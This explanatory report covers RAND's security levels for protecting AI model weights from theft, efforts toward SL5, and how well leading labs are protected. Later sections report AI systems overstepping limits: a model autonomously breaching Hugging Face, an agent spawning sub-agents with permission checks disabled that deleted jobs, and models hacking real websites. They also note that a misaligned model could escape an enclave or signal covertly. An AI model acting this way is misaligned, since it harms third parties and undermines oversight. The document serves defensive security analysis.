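# RAND's security levels for AI model weights, and whether frontier AI can be secured against states

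## What do RAND's five security levels measure, and what does SL5 demand?

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale, SL1 to SL5, for how well an AI developer protects its models against theft. RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization in the United States, published the scale in May 2024. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that it should stop, from a lone amateur at SL1 to the largest operations of the most capable states at SL5. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) introduced the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* because AI companies had begun to promise security in proportion to a model's dangers, but there was no shared way to say how much security a given set of measures provides. They did not rate any company or take a position on which models need which level, but they did say that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024.

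### Why the weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage and are the product of all the spending on chips, data and research. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the structure the model had before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The stolen model then runs without its developer's monitoring or safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. By RAND's count, an irreversible leak of this kind has happened to a top model at least once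 and arguably twice, with a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

RAND's scale focuses on model weights partly because they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture, and any of them could leave with it memorized. Training data often comes from public websites. Weights are bulky, and most people who use them never need to read the file, so the developer can put a narrow interface between users and the weights.

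Two years later, RAND returned to the harder problem of protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, some of which could leak through an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same scale to these insights. It reprints the 2024 attacker classes and levels unchanged, but renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights) to distinguish them from a new set, ISL1 to ISL5 (for insights). The report points out that stolen weights are ready to run, while a stolen insight can improve every model its new owner trains from then on, but only if that owner has the chips, data and engineers to train models. So a state with a strong AI industry might care more about the insights, and perfect protection of the weights would not stop it from taking them.

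### Five classes of attacker

The OC1 to OC5 scale (OC stands for "operational capacity") ranks individual attack operations rather than organizations. One intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. The definitions below come from Nevo and colleagues, as does the wording for the security level that should stop each class of operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Matching level |
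|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 "can likely thwart" |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2 "can likely thwart most" |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 "can likely thwart" |
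| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 "can likely thwart most" |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

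Budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. These figures understate a state's resources because they cover only the operation itself. Nevo and colleagues give the example of an attack estimated to cost $500,000, the price of buying or developing a way to run code through a flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that already has a stock of such flaws would spend far less to use one.

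The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer that stops at SL4 is therefore betting that no leading state will rank its model among the few top priorities that warrant an OC5 operation.

OC3 is unusual because it groups a ten-person criminal team with a disgruntled researcher, who has far fewer resources but much better access. RAND puts them together because defending against each takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 list includes both sets of measures.

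### From attack routes to levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts to decide which defenses belong at which level. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six worked on information security in government national-security roles, and six came from the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organizations and two insider-threat specialists.

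From these interviews and the literature the researchers drew up 38 attack vectors, each of them one route by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. Nearly all have real precedents. The nine categories are:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
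- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Real operations combine several of these. According to press reports that RAND cites, the Stuxnet attackers broke into five vendors and set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a USB stick into Iran's Natanz nuclear plant.

The experts then helped score every vector against every attacker class, from 1 to 5. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance that one operation succeeds, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. The scores assume that the target is an average technology company with SL1 security, plus whatever specific defense the vector is meant to beat. An operation counts as a success if it makes real progress toward obtaining the weights, even if it falls well short of obtaining them. The final scores are a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather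 than an arithmetic mean, and the researchers overruled an expert only where known attacks contradicted the expert's claim.

The scores feed a simple rule. A countermeasure enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it addresses. Six of the 38 rows show how this works:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defenses begin at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
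| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. A side-channel attack reads secrets from a machine's physical traces, such as its timing or stray radio emissions. In the side-channel row, the first score above 1 falls under OC4, so the first countermeasures appear at SL4, where machines that hold weights may not share a room with untrusted devices or be visible from a window. SL5 adds noise and time delays. Bribery becomes feasible at OC3, so SL3 introduces an insider-threat program, with background checks for all employees and a new screening every six months for anyone with access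 to the weights.

Nevo and colleagues count eight vectors that matter only against OC4 and OC5. A company that worries only about criminals can leave these alone. They include backdoors that someone has deliberately built into security products, and job candidates whom a foreign service trained long before they applied. (The published scores contain nine such rows. The count of eight presumably leaves out military takeover, which rises above 1 only at OC5.)

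An attack with a 20 percent chance of success still scores a 1, and so counts as infeasible, but the scores describe a single attempt. With ten independent attempts, the attacker would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The scores can also overstate the risk, because they assume a victim with only basic security and a thief usually needs several successes in a row. It seems best to use the scores to sort defenses, not to estimate the odds of losing the weights. RAND also marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as liable to change very rapidly, so the 2024 scores for those are the least reliable now.

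The rule determines only where a measure first appears. The researchers then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, adding requirements that aren't tied to a single attack vector.

### What each level adds

A system meets a security level if it can withstand a given class of attacker. Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND estimates are the minimum needed to reach that level. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Nevo and colleagues stress that a benchmark is neither a complete standard nor a compliance test. A company could implement every measure and still be vulnerable, or get equal protection from slightly different measures.

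A company can roughly reach SL1 with a modern cloud provider and ordinary security practices, such as multifactor login and a log of who opened the weights. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, not laptops, and staff need a hardware security key to reach them. An accredited outside firm also tests the defenses. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND ranks them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

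At SL3, even authorized researchers can no longer read the weights freely. One arrangement RAND suggests is a server that accepts any code but outputs at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Over a year, that is about 3.5 gigabytes, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. At most 20 people may copy the weights.

SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. For instance, low-bandwidth cables would limit total output to something like 5 percent of the weights' size per year. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights while the model runs, and for a security team of about 100 people.

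From SL3 upward, the benchmarks also require independent security layers, two at SL3 and four at SL4. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately and count the whole system as failed if any layer fails. Multiple layers are required because an attacker with many zero-days will probably break some of them. The number of layers required at each level is based on expert judgment.

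### The SL5 benchmark

On top of all that, SL5 requires the following:

- Every copy of the weights stays in one of two places. The first is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave per month by all routes together. The second is a purpose-built, tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights.
- Nobody works with the system alone, whatever their rank. Several armed guards protect the area at all times, and staff inspect every device in the isolated network, about once a week, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables.
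- Software comes from inside the company or from an extremely reliable source. Any hardware the company did not develop itself needs continuous vetting and a recommendation from a source of the same quality, for example a short list of suppliers from the national security community.
- Protection matches what the US government requires for Top Secret intelligence material, though the company does not need government accreditation.
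- The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight.

SL5's remaining requirements are narrower. Engineers must formally verify the hardware components that the weights' security depends on, which means proving mathematically that their design is correct. The model's computing time must not vary with the values of the weights, because an attacker could learn from the variation. A dedicated team must look for new zero-days, and senior officials and staff with sensitive access must have physical protection. The security rules must stay in force even when the system is down and an exception would bring it back. The encryption keys must have no recovery mechanism.

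Nothing on this list would clearly stop a military takeover, the only attack vector that first appears at SL5. The armed guards and the tamperproof casing come closest. The gap may be deliberate, since RAND scored that vector at 2 even for OC5 and defines SL5 as covering only "most" OC5 operations.

### What "currently not possible" means

In the 2024 report, Nevo and colleagues state three times that SL5 is not currently achievable, but the scope of the claim varies. At the end of the SL5 benchmark, they state it without qualification: "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." In the summary, they limit the claim to models that interact with the internet. When they introduce the SL5 measures, they limit it further, to an internet-connected system whose defenders rely on "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles."

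These versions are consistent if the obstacle in 2024 was that nobody had built the necessary parts, and the surrounding text supports that reading. The researchers say they avoided measures that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. They give five years as an example of how long the missing parts might take, and they expect a developer to need help from the national security community for the full list. Their statement is about the products and practices of 2024, and they do not argue here that SL5 is impossible in principle.

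RAND prefers to keep any model in everyday use inside the tamperproof device, but Nevo and colleagues knew of no existing example. Their open questions include how to stop an attacker from extracting the weights through the device's answers, and how to keep copies synchronized across many chips during training. Those seem to be at least partly research problems. The experts also disagreed about whether any list of measures would be enough against OC5.

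The definition of SL5 is also weaker than those below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its own. A probable reason is that developers have almost no public record of highly resourced state attacks against which to test a claim of SL5. Many national-security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. Completing the benchmark would make the claim reasonable without showing that it is true. A system could therefore reach SL5 without being "state-proof", if that word means that it would likely withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state over a specified period.

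### Theft, and only theft

The 2024 levels cover the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Mimicry includes two attacks that use ordinary queries. In extraction, the attacker reconstructs the weights from the model's answers, and in distillation, the attacker trains a copycat model on those answers. The levels don't cover other misuse of legitimate access, such as a customer persuading a model to help with a crime. Nevo and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. They warn that protecting weights will be significantly harder for a company whose own government's intelligence services are known to run such operations at home.

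RAND's levels also exclude sabotage, such as corrupting a model, damaging a data center or halting a training run. Later writers have used "SL5" more broadly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that works with the AI companies, uses RAND's OC5 attacker but adds the goals of protecting a model's integrity and availability. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. A company that announces "SL5" could therefore be using either RAND's definition or a broader one.

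The difference matters because a measure against theft can make sabotage easier. Under the 2024 benchmark, nobody can recover a lost encryption key, so a thief has no recovery system to attack. But a saboteur who destroyed the keys would also cut off the developer's access to its own weights.

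## Can SL5 be built, and by when?

Weights are easiest to protect when nobody is using them. A developer can encrypt the file and keep it under guard on a machine with no network connection. But to answer a customer, the developer has to decrypt the weights in the memory of AI chips, and those chips must receive requests and send answers over an internet connection that a thief could also use. RAND (2024) assumed that commercial models have to be available online, and much of the difficulty of SL5 follows from that. The main proposals are to limit how much data can leave, to stack independent layers of defense, and to build chips that hide the weights even from the surrounding computers.

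### Limits on output

Output limits work because weights are very large and most answers are small. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes (these numbers are illustrative, not RAND's). Over a connection that carries 1 megabyte a second, an attacker who fully controls the machine could send them out in 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it would take more than six years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. If the limit is physical, such as a cable that can't carry more, it holds even if the attacker has compromised all the software and nobody notices the theft.

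But a busy service might send its customers a million tokens a second. At about 4 bytes of text per token, that is 4 megabytes a second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in less than six days. A cap that lets this traffic through can't stop a thief who hides pieces of the weights in it.

RAND's suggested SL4 cap is 5 percent of the weights' size per year, which for this model is about 3 kilobytes, or 800 tokens, a second. The example service needs over a thousand times as much. The developer could split the service across a thousand sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, but then a thief could exploit a flaw common to all the sites to take a different slice of the weights from each.

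The thief may not need the whole file either. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to plan as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. In the example, stealing the remaining 200 gigabytes would take a little over two days at the faster rate and less than eight months at the slower one.

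RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both camps could be right if they had different systems in mind. A tight bandwidth limit can work for a research cluster but not for a public chatbot. Even on a research cluster, RAND notes, popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to rewrite it or run it inside the protected area.

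The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft SL5 standard, also relies on a physical cap. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated sections of a network with no outside connections. They don't set the exact cap, but they suggest ways to work within it. For example, software inside the enclave could strip out the model's reasoning and pass on only the answer. The model could also send out a high-level plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out.

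The draft's network has no public-facing systems. It is designed mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which the draft expects to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That may be right, but it leaves out the hardest case, which is securing models that serve customers. For those, the best proposal is still RAND's tamperproof device, which did not exist in 2024. RAND's precedent is the hardware that guards the master keys behind secure websites. Such a key is tiny and does one simple job, whereas a frontier model runs across many chips that constantly exchange data.

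### Independent layers

The table below shows what a developer gains by going from SL3's two independent layers to SL5's eight, assuming each layer has a 30 percent chance of failing against a given operation. That figure is again an illustration, not RAND's estimate. The middle column gives the chance that every layer fails if the layers really are independent, which is 0.3 raised to the power of the number of layers. The last column adds a 5 percent chance that some shared weakness defeats every layer at once.

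| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 5% shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9% | 14% |
| Four | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Eight | 0.007% | 5.0% |

With the shared weakness, going from four layers to eight adds almost no security. An administrator with rights over every layer is one such weakness. Another is a supplier whose component sits in every layer, since a foreign intelligence service that tampers with that component can defeat all eight at once. So most of the value of an eight-layer design depends on lowering that 5 percent, which adding layers doesn't do.

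OC5 operations can also last for years, which gives an attacker who breaks one layer unnoticed time to work on the next. If the attacker gets five independent tries at each layer, each with a 30 percent chance of success, and keeps any ground gained, they break any given layer with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, and all eight about 23 percent of the time. The layers protect much better if the defender detects failed attempts and repairs broken layers.

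Thiergart and colleagues include several measures against shared weaknesses. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights. Traffic between sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose it. But they ask for diverse suppliers only "where feasible", and accept that the market sometimes won't provide them. That exception probably covers the most important component, the AI chips, because few companies make leading ones.

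### Chips that keep the weights secret

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing protects data in use by decrypting it only inside a part of a chip that the rest of the machine can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

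Under RAND's conditions, the sealed area must generate the encryption key for the weights and never release it. It may run only code audited and signed in advance, and that code may output only the model's answer. The seal must also withstand physical attack, which the AI chips of 2024 were not designed to do.

Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the chips on sale:

- In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend on a sealed area in the computer's main processor. An attacker who breaks the processor can therefore get at the AI chip. The draft requires the AI chip to enforce these protections itself.
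- Manufacturers leave physical attacks out of the threats that they design against.
- Nothing on the market stops what the draft calls composition attacks, in which each operation is permitted but the sequence leaks the weights. RAND has a simple example of the underlying problem: a function that returns one weight looks harmless, but an attacker can call it again and again until nothing is left to steal.

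The last problem has two candidate fixes. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC has the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order. It also means the system no longer has to trust the main processor. The other option is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them leaks, alone or in combination. Developers could do that without waiting for a chip company, but it would make their software more complicated.

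The hardware fixes take years. Chip designers have to include security features before they finalize a design for manufacturing, so a developer that wants those features in 2029 has to persuade its supplier well before then. Researchers also lose some freedom, because the draft bans writing and running code interactively inside an enclave and requires every program to be tested and signed first.

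### How far the experts disagree

RAND found that experts broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only moderately about SL3, but their views diverged sharply on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. The most contested measures were those that most harmed productivity and company culture. For example, some experts insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or infeasible.

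The experts also agreed more on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which ones improve security the most. A developer that can't finish the whole list by its deadline therefore has no agreed way to decide what to build first.

In an online debate about AI safety plans, one participant defined the goal more exactly, as an 80 to 90 percent chance that one of China's top three cyberattacks of the year would fail to steal the weights within two years. He treated this as roughly what SL5 means, and wanted it in place by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster, with something stronger soon afterward. A critic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody should expect such protection for a file in constant use. He argued that RAND's list omits many standard espionage techniques and that companies would never accept RAND's isolation and supply-chain rules. He had often seen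 organizations ask for high assurance, refuse the only measures that would provide it, and then adopt a weak substitute and call it equivalent. He preferred to plan for what happens after a theft.

Neither side had data. The technical objection is hard to assess without knowing which techniques are missing. The objection about companies' behavior seems stronger because it rests on a familiar pattern, and the costs described above give companies a strong reason to repeat it.

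If the risk of theft is constant, an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years implies a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year, and only a 57 to 77 percent chance of keeping them secure for five years. The two-year odds might be acceptable for a model that will be outdated by then, but they are much less acceptable for one that stays dangerous.

### The 2028–2029 target

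The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants include decision-makers at AI labs, data center operators and chip providers. The draft standard's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though these people don't necessarily endorse all of it.

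Version 0.1 of the standard carries the date March 2026, and the task force posted it as a paper in May. It has 43 controls in 10 families, and takes the form of additions to the US government's main catalog of security controls. It isn't meant to be complete. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that a company has to start years ahead, because it can't add them in a hurry:

- **Buildings.** The protected zones have no windows where safety codes allow, and continuous walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding. Racks that process the weights need shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of a stray signal ten-billionfold.
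- **Chips.** Purchase contracts must specify the security features described above, and the buyer tests a sample of chips before accepting them.
- **Staff.** Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the protected zones without an escort, and they must go in pairs. Rescreening takes place every 13 to 18 months, depending on the level.

Some of these rules would change how companies train models. Each enclave has to stay within one facility and can't have a direct network connection to another enclave. Any transfer above the output cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that spread a training run over several data centers might have to stop, or find a method that needs much less communication. One speculative idea in the draft is to carry updates between sites once a day on physical drives.

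The 2028–2029 date is a target for having the option of SL5, and the draft gives reasons to doubt that it will be met. It leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time and whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. The draft requires companies to screen all outside data for such corruption, but it also says that the best current methods fail against sophisticated attackers and that a breakthrough may not come.

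Still, 2029 is about five years after RAND's report, the period RAND gave as an example for developing the missing parts. An isolated system that is used only for internal research and meets RAND's benchmark against theft seems achievable by then if the chips arrive and a company is willing to bear the cost. The task force's broader goal of keeping the model uncorrupted depends on research that may not succeed. A public service at SL5 needs hardware that the draft gives no schedule for.

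### What only a government can supply

A company can buy shielding and hire guards, but it can't run a government background investigation. The draft's private vetting is modeled on the form that US officials fill out for a security clearance, but it uses only records that a private employer may lawfully see. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Government cooperation would also give companies access to the NSA's best encryption devices and a program of trusted chip factories, which are generally closed to companies without government contracts.

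Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in an essay from around mid-2025, arguing that market incentives won't produce enough security. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and one that spends heavily on protection falls behind rivals that don't. He therefore proposes a national effort over two to three years, led by the White House. The NSA would help companies audit their code, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to rewrite insecure programs automatically. To protect hardware, the government would release some of the anti-tampering technology it has often kept to itself. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with real zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials.

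The largest item is a data center. Nevo wants a feasibility study first, then small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and finally full-scale SL5 facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The pilots would be useful on their own, because a company that trained a model and then discovered it was dangerous could move it there.

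Like the task force, Nevo wants to create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it. This makes the plan easier to accept, since it needn't slow anyone down now. But it also postpones the hardest decision, because a company would still have to choose to use SL5 when its model is most valuable and the delay would hurt most.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 30, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of leading AI labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies as a business decision. The president could handle part of the list above, such as intelligence sharing and the testing exercises, but Nevo's data centers would need money from Congress.

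### AI that hacks

RAND's attacker classes are based on the assumption that skill is scarce, which AI weakens. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws on its own. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies have since released newer models.

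Test environments differ from defended companies, but at least one autonomous breach by an AI model has now occurred outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, one of its models had autonomously breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

This makes the benchmarks out of date, though the definitions of the levels stay the same. Defenses against individual zero-days start at SL2 because RAND's experts thought in 2024 that amateurs were unlikely to find and exploit one. If a cheap AI model lets amateurs do that, those defenses belong at SL1. Likewise, stopping software attacks by a criminal group with good models might require SL4 defenses, even though the group remains an OC3 attacker in every other way. A company that meets the 2024 benchmarks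 for SL3 may therefore no longer have SL3 security.

AI probably affects SL5 less than the levels below it. The attackers it is meant to stop already have many zero-days, and the benchmark assumes this. AI doesn't give a criminal group the other things that make a state dangerous, such as wiretaps on national networks, legal cover, or an agent who has spent years working toward a job at the target.

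Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but Nevo expects them to be slower, because an attacker can try a new tool the day it appears, while a defender has to evaluate it, get approval and then fix systems that people depend on. His worry applies well to large companies, since a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, but less to an SL5 enclave, which runs only a small amount of pre-approved software. The developer can have AI search that software for months before any attacker gets near it. AI-driven hacking therefore strengthens the case for small, isolated systems.

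But the enclave also contains a capable model, and the Hugging Face breach suggests what such a model might do. Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could try to copy itself out of the enclave or sabotage research. They also consider that it might send hidden messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions, which is one reason for the shielded racks. They think defenses against states cover much of this threat, but version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for it.

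## How well are the leading AI companies protected today?

The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. If these sources are right, neither company can count on stopping even a standard operation by a leading state, because that requires SL4. Reuters summarized the story in *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, published by The Jerusalem Post, but could not verify it.

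*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes two former US officials who criticized the companies on the record. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta adds that this could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that what the labs spend on security doesn't match how they talk about risk, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

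*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the method, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low. An outside reviewer can miss a flaw in the company's defenses as easily as a defense it keeps secret.

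A rating around SL3 is also less reassuring about criminals than it sounds. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) described the same practice in every class of attacker the company had investigated, including lone individuals.

### What Anthropic says about its own defenses

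In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report with an appendix on weight security. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, reviews that appendix from a security professional's point of view. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3", on its own scale rather than RAND's. It designed them to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together several new zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too.

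Anthropic had already taken this position in May 2025, when it introduced ASL-3 and described the security measures as protecting weights "against non-state threat actors". That month it also widened the exclusion for insiders from only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

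The exclusion matters for the rating because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. A company could meet every ASL-3 commitment and still fall short of SL3, depending on whom it counts as "sophisticated". So "at or just below" SL3 plausibly describes Anthropic even if one gives the anonymous sources little weight. This reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI, whose rating depends on those sources and on Rosen.

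Anthropic lists ten controls in the appendix. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, hardware security keys, and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. On RAND's benchmark, hardware keys are an SL2 measure, and limits on outgoing data are first suggested at SL3. Confidential computing, which SL4 requires, isn't among the ten. The list is hard to grade because Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the controls without identifying which six. If a caveat exempts one busy system from the limits on outgoing data, for example, those limits might barely slow a thief.

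Two incidents suggest that Anthropic can't always see what is happening on its own machines:

- An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of these agents from the deletion. It believes the agent made an honest mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.
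- The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to an evaluation in which AI models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

Neither incident involved stolen weights, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the first. Both incidents are still evidence against a high rating, because an attacker with months to work benefits from every unmonitored system.

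### What Anthropic's policy promises

RAND's levels also appear in company policy, where it is easy to mistake a recommendation for a commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, pairs each of four capability thresholds with two sets of measures. One set is Anthropic's plan for itself, and the other is what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three of the thresholds have consequences for weight security:

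| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to make novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Roughly SL4 |
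| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Ambitious security research, and logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

SL4 appears only among the recommendations in the right-hand column, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stopped to add protections while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to stay in line with the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. Before the February 2026 rewrite, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.

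The argument about competitors is weaker for weight security than for most safety measures. A thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere if the developer with the best one protects its weights, so that protection helps even if no other company does the same. When a rival has a model that is about as good and leaves it unprotected, a state can steal that one instead, so one company's security may not keep dangerous models out of the state's hands.

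The security level in the bottom row also falls short of the goal it is paired with. Anthropic says a developer at that threshold should be able to argue that theft of its weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if the thieves are teams supported by "top-tier states". It estimates that this would take roughly SL4. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a model that can do the work of a whole AI research team seems like an obvious top priority. SL4 would therefore be enough only if the state failed to recognize what the company had, or chose to use its best operation on something else.

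Anthropic aims higher in one part of its own plan, where it commits to "moonshot" research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", though not to reaching a particular security level by a set date. It had launched these research projects by April 2026.

### Why an outside rating is hard to check

To confirm that a company meets SL3, a reviewer would have to know how many people can copy the weights, how fast data can leave each system that holds them, and whether each of the two security layers could withstand an attack without the other. Outsiders can't see any of this. Even a reviewer with full access would have to use judgment, since RAND did not write its benchmark as a compliance test. Because the FT relied on people familiar with the matter, its readers can't tell which SL3 measures the companies reportedly lack.

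The companies have a good reason to keep the details of their defenses secret, because those details would help attackers. But secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

A better test would be for outsiders to attack the defenses with the company's cooperation and publish the security level they found, without the details. Anthropic has allowed something similar for the system that monitors its internal AI use. A researcher from METR, an independent evaluation group, attacked it for three weeks in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could request an outside review of the August risk report as a whole, but thezvi notes that it had not done so.

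### Spies, visitors and job applicants

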